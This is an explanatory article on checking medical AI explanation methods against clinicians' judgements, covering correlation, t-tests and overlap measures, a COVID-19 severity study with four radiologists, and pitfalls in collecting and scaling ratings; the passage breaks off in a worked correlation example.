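# Validating AI explanations against clinicians' judgement: correlation, t-tests and overlap, and what agreement shows

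## What is compared, and a study that did it with four radiologists

Machine-learning models in medicine take in a patient's data and output a diagnosis or a prognosis, such as "pneumonia" or a 70% risk of needing intensive care. Many are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why a particular patient got a particular output. Explanation methods try to show why by giving each part of the input, such as the patient's age, oxygen saturation or a patch of the X-ray, an importance score, and the full set of scores is the explanation. A local explanation accounts for a single output, while a global one accounts for the model's behaviour across patients. For images, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap, a coloured layer over the picture with one score per pixel or patch.

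Developers often validate such explanations against clinicians' judgement. Several clinicians look at the same cases and state what mattered to their judgement by rating a variable on a scale, ticking it on a list, or outlining a part of the image (a reference region). The developers then compute an agreement score. Pearson correlation shows whether the model's scores and the clinicians' ratings rise and fall together from case to case. A paired t-test tests whether their averages differ. Intersection over union (IoU) suits ticked variables and outlined regions, and divides the size of two sets' overlap by the size of their union.

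### Where importance scores come from

Explanation methods compute quite different things. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk with no information about the patient, 50% with oxygen saturation alone, 40% with age alone and 70% with both. Oxygen saturation adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is 25. Age adds 10 or 20, so its score is 15. The two scores add up to 40 points, the difference between 30% and 70%.

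*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one patient's input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum, to those outputs. Copies closer to the original input count for more in the fit. The weights in the sum are the importance scores.

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts at a baseline input such as a black image and moves in small steps to the real one, adding up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's sum by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. A black pixel therefore scores zero against a black baseline, even if it affects the model's output.

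*Grad-CAM* (2016) works further inside the network, at the last layer that keeps a spatial layout. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by its influence on the output and adds them up. The maps are small, so the heatmap is coarse once stretched over the image. Occlusion needs no access to the network's interior. It slides a blank patch across the image and records how much the output changes at each position.

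Nearly all of these procedures need a way to represent a missing input or a rule for which altered inputs count as close to the original. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the methods into one notation and conclude that none is free of such assumptions. These choices matter in practice. The paper cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An agreement score therefore depends on both the model and the explanation method, and either could cause a low score.

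### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what clinicians consider relevant. Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is how well it matches what the model's output depends on. The distinction comes from work on language, where *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives a clear example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A developer adds a second network that writes a reason for each of the model's decisions, and trains it on reasons that people wrote. This training makes the reasons convincing, but nothing ties them to how the model reached its decision.

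Clinicians can judge only the plausibility of an explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) argues that neither people's opinions nor their annotations can measure faithfulness, because people have no knowledge of a model's internal decision process. A radiologist's outline records where the disease is visible, and it would be the same for any model, including one whose output depends on something else. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports a further objection from the literature, that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the accuracy of the underlying model rather than the faithfulness of the explanation.

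Four staff members of the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency that regulates medical devices in the United States, built both ideas into a framework for medical AI. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, proposed four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Add noise or rotate the image, then compare heatmaps |
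| Plausibility | Match with experts' annotations | Overlap or correlation with the annotations |
| Fidelity | Match with the model's internal workings | Alter the model or the input, then compare |
| Usefulness | Effect on a clinician's performance of the task | Have clinicians do the task with and without the explanation |

Lago and colleagues propose testing explanations against the criteria in order. The first three need only data that developers already have, so developers can use them to screen out poor explanations before anyone recruits clinicians for a new study of usefulness.

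They tried the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, in which the exact position of every lesion was known. Half of the images had a single lesion. A network trained to detect lesions produced the outputs, and two methods related to Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. Eigen CAM extracts the dominant patterns in the network's feature maps, while Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one by one and records the effect. Changes in radiation dose and rotation altered the heatmaps noticeably even when the detector's accuracy stayed steady. Ablation CAM's heatmaps overlapped better with the true lesions than Eigen CAM's, and they also did better on fidelity.

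Plausibility and fidelity agreed in that demonstration, but they can differ. Lago and colleagues give the example of a flawed model that separates sick from healthy patients by patient information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap highlighting that text would score badly against a tumour outline, yet it would describe the model correctly. The printed text is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not evidence of disease.

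The example reveals a problem with the proposed order, because a developer who discards explanations for low plausibility before testing fidelity would discard that heatmap and lose the best available warning that the model is broken. Lago and colleagues also advise evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently, which is the better policy for finding shortcuts. They set no pass mark for any criterion, leaving thresholds to be justified for each application. The journal version, *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), states that it represents the authors' views and not FDA policy.

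### Four claims that rest on one number

Developers who report good agreement with clinicians may be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence. For example, a model might output "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) with a heatmap over the upper left chest, where several radiologists have also outlined the air.

That the explanation looks right to clinicians is what the agreement score measures, at least for these clinicians and these cases.

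The claim that the model's output depends on the air is about faithfulness. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by putting a drain into the chest, and the drain may lie in the same part of the image as the air. If the output depended on the drain, the heatmap could still fall inside the radiologists' outline. Testing the claim requires an experiment on the model, such as removing the drain from the image and running the model again.

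Checking whether the model's output is correct requires a reference diagnosis or a known outcome for the patient. A plausible heatmap can accompany a wrong diagnosis, for instance when the model and the radiologists both focus on a skin fold that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung.

That the explanation helps clinicians decide better is a claim about people. It needs a comparison of their decisions with and without the explanation.

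In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) encountered several of these gaps when they compared heatmaps from chest X-ray models with experts' boxes and outlines. For an enlarged heart, one model had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that a random patient with the condition had a 90% chance of getting a higher output than a random patient without it. The mean IoU of its heatmaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.35, depending on the explanation method. For pneumothorax, the same model had an AUC of 0.78, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but IoUs of only 0.01 to 0.03. Cohen and colleagues could not tell from these numbers whether the model used spurious features, the annotations were wrong, or another condition in the image indicated the diagnosis. One of the two radiologists in their reader study suspected that the model was using the chest tube.

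The reader study also bears on the claim about better decisions. The radiologists viewed 240 positive predictions, half of them false, once with conventional heatmaps and once with Cohen and colleagues' new explanations. On a five-point scale, the new explanations raised confidence in the true predictions by 0.15 on average. Confidence in the false predictions also rose, by a statistically insignificant 0.04, though explanations that helped people catch errors should have lowered it. Cohen and colleagues raised overconfidence as a concern.

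### A COVID-19 model with two kinds of data

Guarrasi, Tronchin and colleagues (2022) used all three common agreement measures on one set of cases in *Multimodal Explainability via Latent Shift applied to COVID-19 stratification*. They built a model that predicts how severe a patient's COVID-19 will become, explained its predictions using a method based on Cohen and colleagues' latent shift, and had four radiologists check the explanations. They first posted the work in December 2022 and published it in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2024.

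The data came from AIforCOVID, a public archive of 820 patients from six Italian hospitals, with a chest X-ray and clinical variables recorded when each patient entered hospital. The task was to classify each patient as mild or severe. The 384 mild patients went home or stayed in hospital without breathing support, while the 436 severe patients needed non-invasive ventilation or intensive care, or died. Guarrasi and colleagues used 34 clinical variables, leaving out any that would directly indicate the outcome.

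Their model consists of two autoencoders and a classifier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code, and then rebuilds the input from that list. One autoencoder compresses the clinical variables into 8 numbers, and the other compresses the X-ray into 4,608. The classifier takes all 4,616 numbers and outputs the probabilities of "mild" and "severe".

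The explanation comes from pushing the latent code until the classifier changes its answer. Write *h* for a patient's code and *C*(*h*) for the classifier's output. The method computes the gradient of *C*, which gives the direction in which small changes to the code affect the output most, and shifts the code against it:

*h*(λ) = *h* − λ · ∂*C*(*h*)/∂*h*

The number λ sets the size of the shift. It starts at 0 and increases in steps of 10 until the predicted class changes, for example from severe to mild. The decoders then turn the shifted code back into an X-ray and a set of clinical values, which show what this patient would have to look like for the model to output the other class.

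Cohen and colleagues explain that changing the pixels directly along the gradient would also flip the predicted class, but with scattered alterations too faint for a person to see. Changing the code instead tends to make visible changes to the anatomy, because the decoder can only produce images of the kind it learned to rebuild. The decoder also limits the explanation, because a feature it cannot reproduce cannot appear in the heatmap.

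Guarrasi and colleagues derive two kinds of importance score from the shift. The score for each data type, clinical or X-ray, is the average absolute change across its part of the code. This equals λ times the average size of the gradient over that part, so a patient who needs a larger λ to flip the prediction gets higher scores for both data types, all else being equal. The score for a single variable or pixel is the absolute difference between its rebuilt values before and after the shift. If the rebuilt oxygen saturation, on a scale from 0 to 1, went from 0.35 to 0.80, its score would be 0.45.

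The model predicted about as accurately as the best earlier model on the same data. In ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the patients in turn served as the test set, its accuracy was 76.75%, compared with 76.90% for the earlier model. When the test patients all came from a hospital absent from the training data, accuracy was 74.21%. Pre-training the two autoencoders helped considerably, since a version trained in a single stage reached 70.38%.

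### What the radiologists did

Guarrasi and colleagues selected 96 patients at random and gave their data to four radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience. The radiologists worked without conferring. For each patient, they looked at the X-ray and clinical variables together and predicted the course of the disease. They then rated how much each data type had mattered to that prediction, from 1 (insignificant) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (important), and could give both the same rating. Finally, they selected the most useful clinical variables and outlined the useful areas of the X-ray with a segmentation tool.

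Guarrasi and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. For example, ratings of 4 and 2 become 0.88 and 0.12. The selected variables and outlined regions are yes-or-no judgements, so the researchers also made the model's scores binary, counting a variable or pixel as important if it scored at least 0.5 and unimportant otherwise.

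The survey doubled as a contest in prediction. The radiologists' accuracy ran from 68.75% to 76.04%, and the model's was 76.77%. The averages hide a difference in style. The radiologists were cautious about predicting a severe course: they recognised between 43.75% and 70.83% of the severe cases, where the model recognised 78.54%. In exchange they were right about 75% to 93.75% of the mild cases, against 74.57% for the model. (An accuracy of 76.77% would be 73.7 patients out of 96, so the model's figure is presumably an average over several trained copies.)

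### The agreement scores

For the two data types, Guarrasi and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation and the paired t-test between the model's importance scores and each radiologist's ratings across the patients. They counted a high correlation as a sign of coherence only if the t-test found no significant difference (p > 0.05). For variables and regions, they computed the IoU. They also computed every measure between each pair of radiologists, which provides a baseline for the model's results that many validations leave out.

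| Pair | Correlation, data types | t-test p-value, data types | IoU, variables (%) | IoU, regions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and radiologist 1 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 52.37 | 59.62 |
| Model and radiologist 2 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 54.72 | 62.97 |
| Model and radiologist 3 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 53.52 | 63.77 |
| Model and radiologist 4 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 51.31 | 64.63 |
| Two radiologists (range over six pairs) | 0.77–0.90 | 0.28–0.50 | 51.23–55.43 | 60.56–63.42 |

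A correlation of 1 would mean that scores and ratings lie on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation. The study reports one correlation per pair, without separate figures for the clinical data and the X-ray. All the p-values were well above 0.05, so no t-test showed a significant difference in averages. The mean IoU between the model and the radiologists was 52.98% for variables and 62.75% for regions. About half of the variables marked by either the model or the radiologist were marked by both.

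On every measure, the model agrees with the radiologists about as well as they agree with one another. For regions, its average agreement with them is 62.75%, slightly higher than the 62.10% average for the six pairs of radiologists.

Guarrasi and colleagues then put three established methods through the same comparison. They applied each to the clinical data and to the X-rays and averaged the overlap across the four radiologists:

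| Explanation method | IoU, variables (%) | IoU, regions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent shift | 52.98 | 62.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.10 | 63.20 |
| LIME | 52.70 | 62.90 |
| SHAP | 53.05 | 63.10 |

The four methods were within half a percentage point of one another, and none of the differences was statistically significant. That is surprisingly close, given how often methods explain the same prediction differently. But the study compared the methods only with the radiologists, and methods can overlap equally with an outline while highlighting somewhat different parts of it.

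For the last comparison, Guarrasi and colleagues trained one model on the clinical variables alone and another on the X-rays alone. Accuracy in cross-validation fell to 75.78% and 74.14%, drops that they report as statistically significant. But agreement with the radiologists hardly changed, with a mean IoU of 53.29% for the variables and 62.64% for the regions.

The table for the single-data models also lists the overlap between pairs of radiologists, and those values differ from the ones in the main table. For radiologists 2 and 4, the overlap in selected variables is 54.66% in one table and 52.54% in the other. The radiologists answered a single survey, and their answers cannot depend on which model someone trained afterwards. Guarrasi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. It is small, at most about two percentage points, but larger than any difference between the four explanation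 methods.

### How Guarrasi and colleagues read the results

They describe the correlations between the method and the radiologists, and among the radiologists, as showing a "high measure of dependency", and conclude that the importance scores for the two data types are reasonable. From the IoUs they conclude that the overlap between model and radiologist is of the same magnitude as the overlap between radiologists. Both conclusions are about plausibility, which is what the survey measured.

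They go further and infer from the overlap that the model "concentrates on the relevant features of each modality" (data type) when it makes its prediction. This is a claim about faithfulness, because it concerns what the output depends on. They support it with the agreement with the radiologists and with the way latent shift works, since the scores do come from a change that flips the classifier's answer. They take the near-identical results of the other three methods as a sign that latent shift is in line with the state of the art, and the stable overlap of the single-data models as a sign that the explanations are robust to a missing data type.

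Guarrasi and colleagues also relate agreement to correctness, using four patients whom the radiologist had classified correctly. In the two that the model also got right, one mild and one severe, the model and the radiologist picked the same clinical variables, and the heatmap largely covered the outlined region. In the two that the model got wrong, three of the five top variables matched in the mild case and none in the severe case, and the regions barely overlapped in either. Guarrasi and colleagues speculate that attention to the wrong evidence may have caused the errors, but four patients are too few to support more than a conjecture. The paper does not report average overlap separately for the correct and incorrect predictions among the 96.

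The researchers expect the scores to guide radiologists in clinical use to the data type, the variables and the areas of the X-ray that deserve most attention. The survey did not test this, because it recorded how radiologists judge the patients, not how seeing an explanation changes their judgements. One limitation the researchers list is that the explanations depend on how well the model classifies and rebuilds its inputs. They call the comparison with the radiologists a sanity check, "very time-consuming" but very useful, and count its result as validation of the method.

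## Collecting clinicians' judgements in a form that can be compared

### Which question to ask

Guarrasi and colleagues had their radiologists make a prediction about an individual patient and then say what had mattered to it. Developers can also ask what matters in a disease generally, or what a model ought to use, and the same doctor may answer all three questions differently. A paediatrician may consider immunodeficiency one of the most serious risks in pneumonia, but give it no weight when assessing a child whose immune system is normal.

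| Question to clinicians | Explanation to compare with the answers |
|---|---|
| What drove your decision on this patient? | Local: the scores for that patient's output |
| What matters in this disease? | Global: the scores averaged over many patients |
| What should a model use? | Global, though a mismatch may be the clinicians' error and not the model's |

Even a question about a single patient needs careful wording. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains that SHAP scores use the average patient as their baseline. If every patient in the data has a cough, cough scores zero, although a doctor might name it as the first reason to suspect pneumonia. Asking clinicians what makes a child's risk higher or lower than that of other children with pneumonia comes closer to what SHAP computes.

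Scores can also be positive or negative. Suppose a normal oxygen saturation lowers a child's predicted risk by 12 points. A doctor who found the same reading reassuring might rate its importance 5 out of 5. That rating would seem to conflict with a score of −12 but agree with its absolute value, 12. Developers should either also ask clinicians whether each finding raises or lowers the risk, or compare the ratings with absolute scores.

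Global SHAP scores usually have no sign. *Decision Trees for Predicting Mortality in Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation*, a study of heart-valve patients, gives the usual formula for the importance of variable *m* across *n* patients, where φ(*j*, *m*) is the variable's score for patient *j*:

φ(*m*) = (|φ(1, *m*)| + |φ(2, *m*)| + … + |φ(*n*, *m*)|) / *n*

A variable that adds 20 points for half the patients and subtracts 20 for the other half has a global importance of 20, though its signed average is zero. The formula also gives more weight to variables that matter a little to everyone than to those that matter a lot to a few. If immunodeficiency adds 30 points for the 2% of children who have it and subtracts 0.6 for the rest, its global importance is only 1.2. If pulse rate moves every child's risk by 5 points, its global importance is 5. But a doctor rating the importance of immunodeficiency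 will probably picture a child who has it.

Asking doctors what drove their decisions assumes that they know. *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) tested this assumption with 35 general practitioners around Plymouth. Each doctor marked how likely they were to prescribe a drug for raised cholesterol to each of 130 imaginary patients who had it. The cases listed 13 cues, such as age, smoking and diabetes, which varied almost independently, so that a regression could estimate how much weight each doctor gave to each cue. The doctors then rated the influence of every cue from 0 to 10, and the interviewer added a plus or minus sign for its direction.

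Of the 34 doctors interviewed, 31 said that a family history of heart disease had made them more likely to prescribe. In the regressions, family history had a significant positive effect for only 7 of 33. Diabetes had the same median rating as family history, 7 out of 10, but it had a significant positive effect for 20 doctors. Doctors who said they had ignored a cue had usually ignored it.

A cue with a non-significant weight may still have influenced a doctor's decisions, and a linear regression can miss a cue that a doctor uses only in combination with others. *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* found that doctors had good insight into their own strategies on a similar task with eight cues instead of 13. Still, a low rating is better evidence that a doctor ignored a cue than a high rating is that the doctor used it, so a model could match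 doctors' statements closely but their decisions poorly.

Clinicians may also weigh information differently from how a good model should. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* compared the weight nurses gave to vital signs with the weight those signs should have had. In written cases, nurses gave too little weight to consciousness, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure, and too much to heart rate and temperature, so a model that agreed perfectly with them would repeat their mistakes.

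### Who answers, and what they see first

Panels of clinicians are usually small. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support and found that most had fewer than 25 clinicians. Many developers consult no clinicians. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites a review of 512 articles on explainable AI in which almost 60% had no evaluation.

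The clinicians' specialty matters as well as their number. The best people to ask are those who make the decision the model predicts. A radiologist, for example, can expertly outline a shadow on the lung but may have less practice at weighing blood results. If several specialties share the decision, developers should recruit from each and keep each specialty's answers separate.

Clinicians should give their own judgements before they see the model's explanation. *Patient-Specific Explanations for Predictions of Clinical Outcomes* (Tajgardoon, Samayamuthu and colleagues, 2019) showed how much approval an explanation can get when clinicians see it first. Three physicians reviewed 40 patients with pneumonia, for whom a model had predicted whether they would die or have severe complications. For each patient, the physicians received a case description, the actual outcome, the model's prediction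 and six features, and marked whether they agreed with each feature. For 30 patients these were the six features that LIME ranked highest. For the other 10, the researchers replaced them with the six ranked lowest. The physicians knew that some explanations were fabricated, but not which.

| Patients | Real features accepted | Fabricated features accepted |
|---|---|---|
| With a bad outcome | 81% | 27% |
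| Without a bad outcome | 76% | 77% |
| All | 78% | 52% |

Tajgardoon and colleagues conclude that the physicians could tell valid explanations from invalid ones, but this holds only for the patients who did badly. For the others, the physicians accepted fabricated features as readily as real ones, perhaps because almost any normal finding looks like a good reason to predict a low risk. A physician's acceptance of an explanation for a low-risk patient is therefore very weak evidence that the explanation is valid.

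It is better to collect clinicians' judgements before showing them the explanation, as a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did. According to Gambetti and colleagues, physicians ranked the key features before seeing LIME's explanation, and at least two features matched 69% of the time. By contrast, the five clinicians in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) rated SHAP explanations they had been shown. Their mean ratings of 3.60 to 4.60 measure how acceptable they found the explanations, and the paper rightly treats these ratings as a preliminary usability result.

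The model's output needs hiding too, but clinicians must know which finding they are being asked about. In ChestX-ray14, a public collection of X-rays, a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes after seeing the name of the finding, which software had extracted from the written report (Qiu, 2026, *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*). Boxes drawn this way suit comparison with a heatmap for the same finding, but naming the finding encourages the radiologist to mark something even where the software was wrong. It is safer to ask for the clinician's own diagnosis first, then for the evidence of the named finding, and to allow "not present" as an answer.

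Published descriptions should state what "blind" means. Guarrasi and colleagues call their survey double-blind, but the only restriction they describe is that the radiologists could not confer.

### Which patients to include

Tajgardoon and colleagues used only patients for whom the model was both correct and confident, so their results cannot show how clinicians would judge its explanations when it is wrong. A random sample includes errors, but there may be too few of them. Guarrasi and colleagues' sample of 96 patients would include about 22 errors at an accuracy of about 77%, but only about five at 95%. Developers of accurate models should deliberately include more cases that the model got wrong and report the results for those cases separately.

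Images of healthy patients raise a different problem because clinicians have nothing to outline on them. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested heatmaps on X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. Of the 3,000 Vietnamese X-rays, 774 had reference boxes. When an image has no reference region, the IoU is zero if the heatmap highlights anything and undefined (zero divided by zero) if it highlights nothing. Leaving these images out excludes the model's false alarms on healthy patients from the evaluation. Developers need a separate measure for these images, such as how much of the image the heatmap highlights.

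### What each answer format loses

| Format | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Degree of importance | A common scale, since one doctor's 3 may be another's 4 |
| Rank | Order | The distance between neighbours, and any ties |
| Selected variables | Important or not | Degree and order |
| Single point | Position | Size and shape |
| Box | Position and rough size | Shape |
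| Outline | Position, size and shape | Differences in importance within the outline |
| Eye tracking | Where a clinician looked, and for how long | The reason for looking |

Tajgardoon and colleagues lost some information by using a yes-or-no format. They told the physicians to reject a feature if its weight or direction was wrong. Headache appeared in all 30 real explanations, and the majority can have accepted it in only one or two of them, because the agreement rate rises from 78% to 93% when headache is excluded. Yet two physicians considered headache mildly supportive of the prediction, and one did not consider it supportive. Perhaps some of them thought it was relevant but that LIME gave it too much weight. We cannot tell from their answers, which do not separate weight from direction.

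Marking lesions with boxes lowers the overlap scores of accurate heatmaps. A round lesion fills only 79% of the smallest square around it, so a heatmap that covered the lesion perfectly would have an IoU of 0.79 with the box. The instructions can also affect what clinicians mark. *Radiomics-Guided Global-Local Transformer for Weakly Supervised Pathology Localization in Chest X-Rays* (2022) had two radiologists box ten images, with 90 seconds for each. Their target is described as the "clinically relevant region of interest" in the text but as the "most salient image region" in a figure caption. A bright metal implant could be the most salient part of an X-ray without being clinically relevant.

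A single point is quick to mark, but even experts sometimes place it outside the finding. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, radiologists marked the most representative point of each of 520 findings, and 11% of their points fell outside the reference outline.

Eye tracking does not rely on clinicians' self-knowledge, because they don't have to report their reasoning. But a radiologist may look at a spot because it is abnormal, because it is on a mental checklist, or because it is on the way to somewhere else. *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2025) acknowledges that eye-tracking data do not directly reveal the intention behind a look. Gaze also depends on anatomy. When five radiologists read 41 chest X-rays for *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), they looked longest at the central area with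 the heart and lungs.

Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, measured how much this habit inflates agreement. For 91 chest X-rays, they correlated each of five radiologists' gaze maps with the average map of the other four, and found a mean correlation of 0.632. A plain mask covering the lungs and the space between them, which contained no information about disease, reached 0.637.

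The researchers then subtracted each map's correlation with the average gaze pattern across all the X-rays. After this subtraction, the radiologists scored 0.028, the mask −0.187 and the best Grad-CAM heatmap 0.029. So the heatmap did as well as a radiologist at identifying what was specific to an image, but the radiologists barely agreed on that themselves. They scored −0.056 on the 17 normal X-rays and 0.048 on the abnormal ones.

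### Combining several clinicians

Averaging can hide disagreement. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 have the same mean, 3.67, as ratings of 4, 4 and 3. A majority vote that counts 4 or more as "important" also gives the same result for both sets.

When clinicians select variables, the measured agreement can depend on how their selections are combined. *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* lists the 20 variables, out of 40, that one of its methods ranked highest, and marks those that two medical experts had chosen. At least one expert had chosen 17 of the 20, but both had chosen only 7. Developers could therefore report a match of 85% if they count variables chosen by either expert, or 35% if they count only those chosen by both.

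The same happens with outlines. Suppose two radiologists each outline 100 pixels, of which 60 are shared, and a heatmap covers exactly the first radiologist's outline. The heatmap's IoU is 1 with the first outline, 0.43 with the second, 0.71 with their union and 0.60 with the part they share. Each further radiologist can only enlarge the union, so scoring against it favours large, vague heatmaps.

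A consensus meeting suits questions with a right answer, such as whether there is fluid around the lung. Doctors may base their decisions on different things without any of them being wrong, and a meeting to agree on what mattered may end up recording the most senior person's view.

The best default is to keep each clinician's answers separate, as Guarrasi and colleagues did, because developers can compute a mean or a majority from them later but cannot recover them from a mean. A model tends to correlate better with the average of four people than with one person's answers, because the average contains less individual noise. Developers who compare a model with an average should therefore also compare each clinician with the average of the others, as Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues did.

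### Three paediatricians and a pneumonia model

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, compared averaged ratings with a global explanation. They used records of 8,464 admissions to National Taiwan University Hospital from 2010 to 2019, and trained models to predict whether a child would go to intensive care or die within 24 hours, as happened in 1,166 of the admissions. The best model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.987 on admissions not used to train it.

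Liu and colleagues had three physicians rate the importance of the variables on a 5-point scale. They averaged the ratings, ranked the variables by average rating and compared this ranking with the model's SHAP ranking. The physicians' top five were immunodeficiency, lowest oxygen saturation, solid tumours, respiratory disease and cardiovascular disease. The model's top five were lowest pulse rate, peak body temperature, age, lowest diastolic blood pressure and cardiovascular disease.

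The two top-ten lists shared three variables: cardiovascular disease, neuropsychological disease and lowest systolic blood pressure. Liu and colleagues take this as support for the model's explainability, but the support is weak because the model had up to 41 variables, and two lists of ten drawn at random from 41 would share 2.4 on average.

The physicians and the model differed most on immunodeficiency and solid tumours, which the physicians rated high and the model scored very low. Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals treat such children early and so keep them out of intensive care. If so, the physicians were right that these conditions are dangerous, and the model's low scores correctly reflected the outcomes of children treated early. Rarity could also explain the mismatch, because a condition that few children have tends to get a low global SHAP score.

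A match could also have been misleading. Children who went to intensive care had a lower median peak temperature than the others (37.6°C against 38.4°C), so the model probably treats a low temperature as the danger sign. A paediatrician who rated temperature as important might have had high fever in mind, and this would count as agreement if the two lists didn't record whether high or low values indicated danger.

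Three paediatric infectious-disease specialists, with 5, 10 and over 20 years of experience, had selected and ranked variables while the researchers were assembling the data. Apparently the same three gave the ratings. This selection tends to raise agreement because it favours variables that the physicians already consider relevant. The paper does not state whether they had seen the SHAP ranking before rating. It also attributes the SHAP ranking to the random forest in one place and to XGBoost, another model, in the top-ten comparison.

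### Putting answers and scores on one scale

Liu and colleagues compared only the order of the variables. Comparing the sizes of scores and ratings requires a common scale, and each way of rescaling discards something. For ratings *a* and *b* of two data types, the softmax that Guarrasi and colleagues used gives the first a share of

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Only the difference between the ratings remains:

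| Ratings | Softmax | Each rating divided by their sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.56 and 0.44 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.83 and 0.17 |
| 5 and 5, or 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

Softmax can give identical shares for a radiologist who found both data types very useful and one who found both nearly useless. The result also depends on the length of the scale. Ratings of 10 and 8 out of 10 express much the same preference as 5 and 4 out of 5, but softmax turns the first pair into 0.88 and 0.12 and the second into 0.73 and 0.27.

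Min-max scaling, which is common for heatmaps, subtracts the lowest score from every score and divides by the range. The highest-scoring pixel always becomes 1 and the lowest 0, however little the model responded to the image. A heatmap with scores between 0.001 and 0.003 then looks as strong as one with scores between 0.1 and 0.9, so a healthy patient's image can seem to contain a clear finding. A single extreme pixel makes the other pixels look weaker. Scores of 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 become 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but if one more pixel scores 2, they become 0, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. With signed scores, min-max scaling also moves the zero. Scores of −0.3, 0 and 0.1 become 0, 0.75 and 1, so a pixel that had no effect looks important.

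Correlated variables cause a mismatch between SHAP scores and doctors' ratings that no rescaling can remove. Suppose a model adds 20 points of risk if either or both of creatinine and urea, two blood markers of kidney function, are high. For a patient with both high, SHAP gives a marker 20 points if it is added first and none if it is added second, then averages the two, so each marker scores 10. Age, with 15 points, then ranks above both markers, although kidney function as a whole contributed more. Another model might use only creatinine, in which case urea would score nothing. A doctor doesn't have to split a fixed total between the markers, and may well rate both 5.

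The remedy is to ask clinicians about kidney function as one item and to add each patient's two signed SHAP scores together before taking absolute values. Such grouping could also have helped with the pneumonia model, which had separate variables for lowest systolic, initial systolic and lowest diastolic blood pressure.

### What to fix before seeing any result

With so many reasonable options, developers who choose after seeing the scores can easily pick the flattering ones. They should settle these points in writing first:

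- the exact question, and whether answers include a direction
- the number and specialty of the clinicians, and what they see before answering
- how to choose patients, including errors and healthy patients, and how to score an image with no reference region
- the answer format, and which related variables count as one item
- the rule for combining clinicians
- the rescaling and any cut-off
- the agreement measure, and what result would count as a failure

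## Correlating the model's importance scores with clinicians' ratings

To calculate Pearson's correlation, *r*, developers pair each importance score, *x*, with a clinician's rating, *y*, of the same variable or data type. With means *x̄* and *ȳ*, the formula is:

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

The top of the fraction is positive if high scores tend to go with high ratings. The bottom keeps *r* between −1 and 1.

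### Six variables by hand

Suppose a doctor rates how much six findings raised the risk of one child with pneumonia. Two models give local SHAP scores for the same child, in percentage points of risk:

| Variable | Doctor's rating (1–5) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 5 | 12 | 45 |
| Breathing rate | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Age | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Heart disease | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Temperature | 2 | 2 | 5 |
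| Pulse rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Model A's scores average 6 and the ratings average 3, so the calculation for model A starts from these distances:

| Variable | Score − 6 | Rating − 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Breathing rate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 2 | 0 | 0 |
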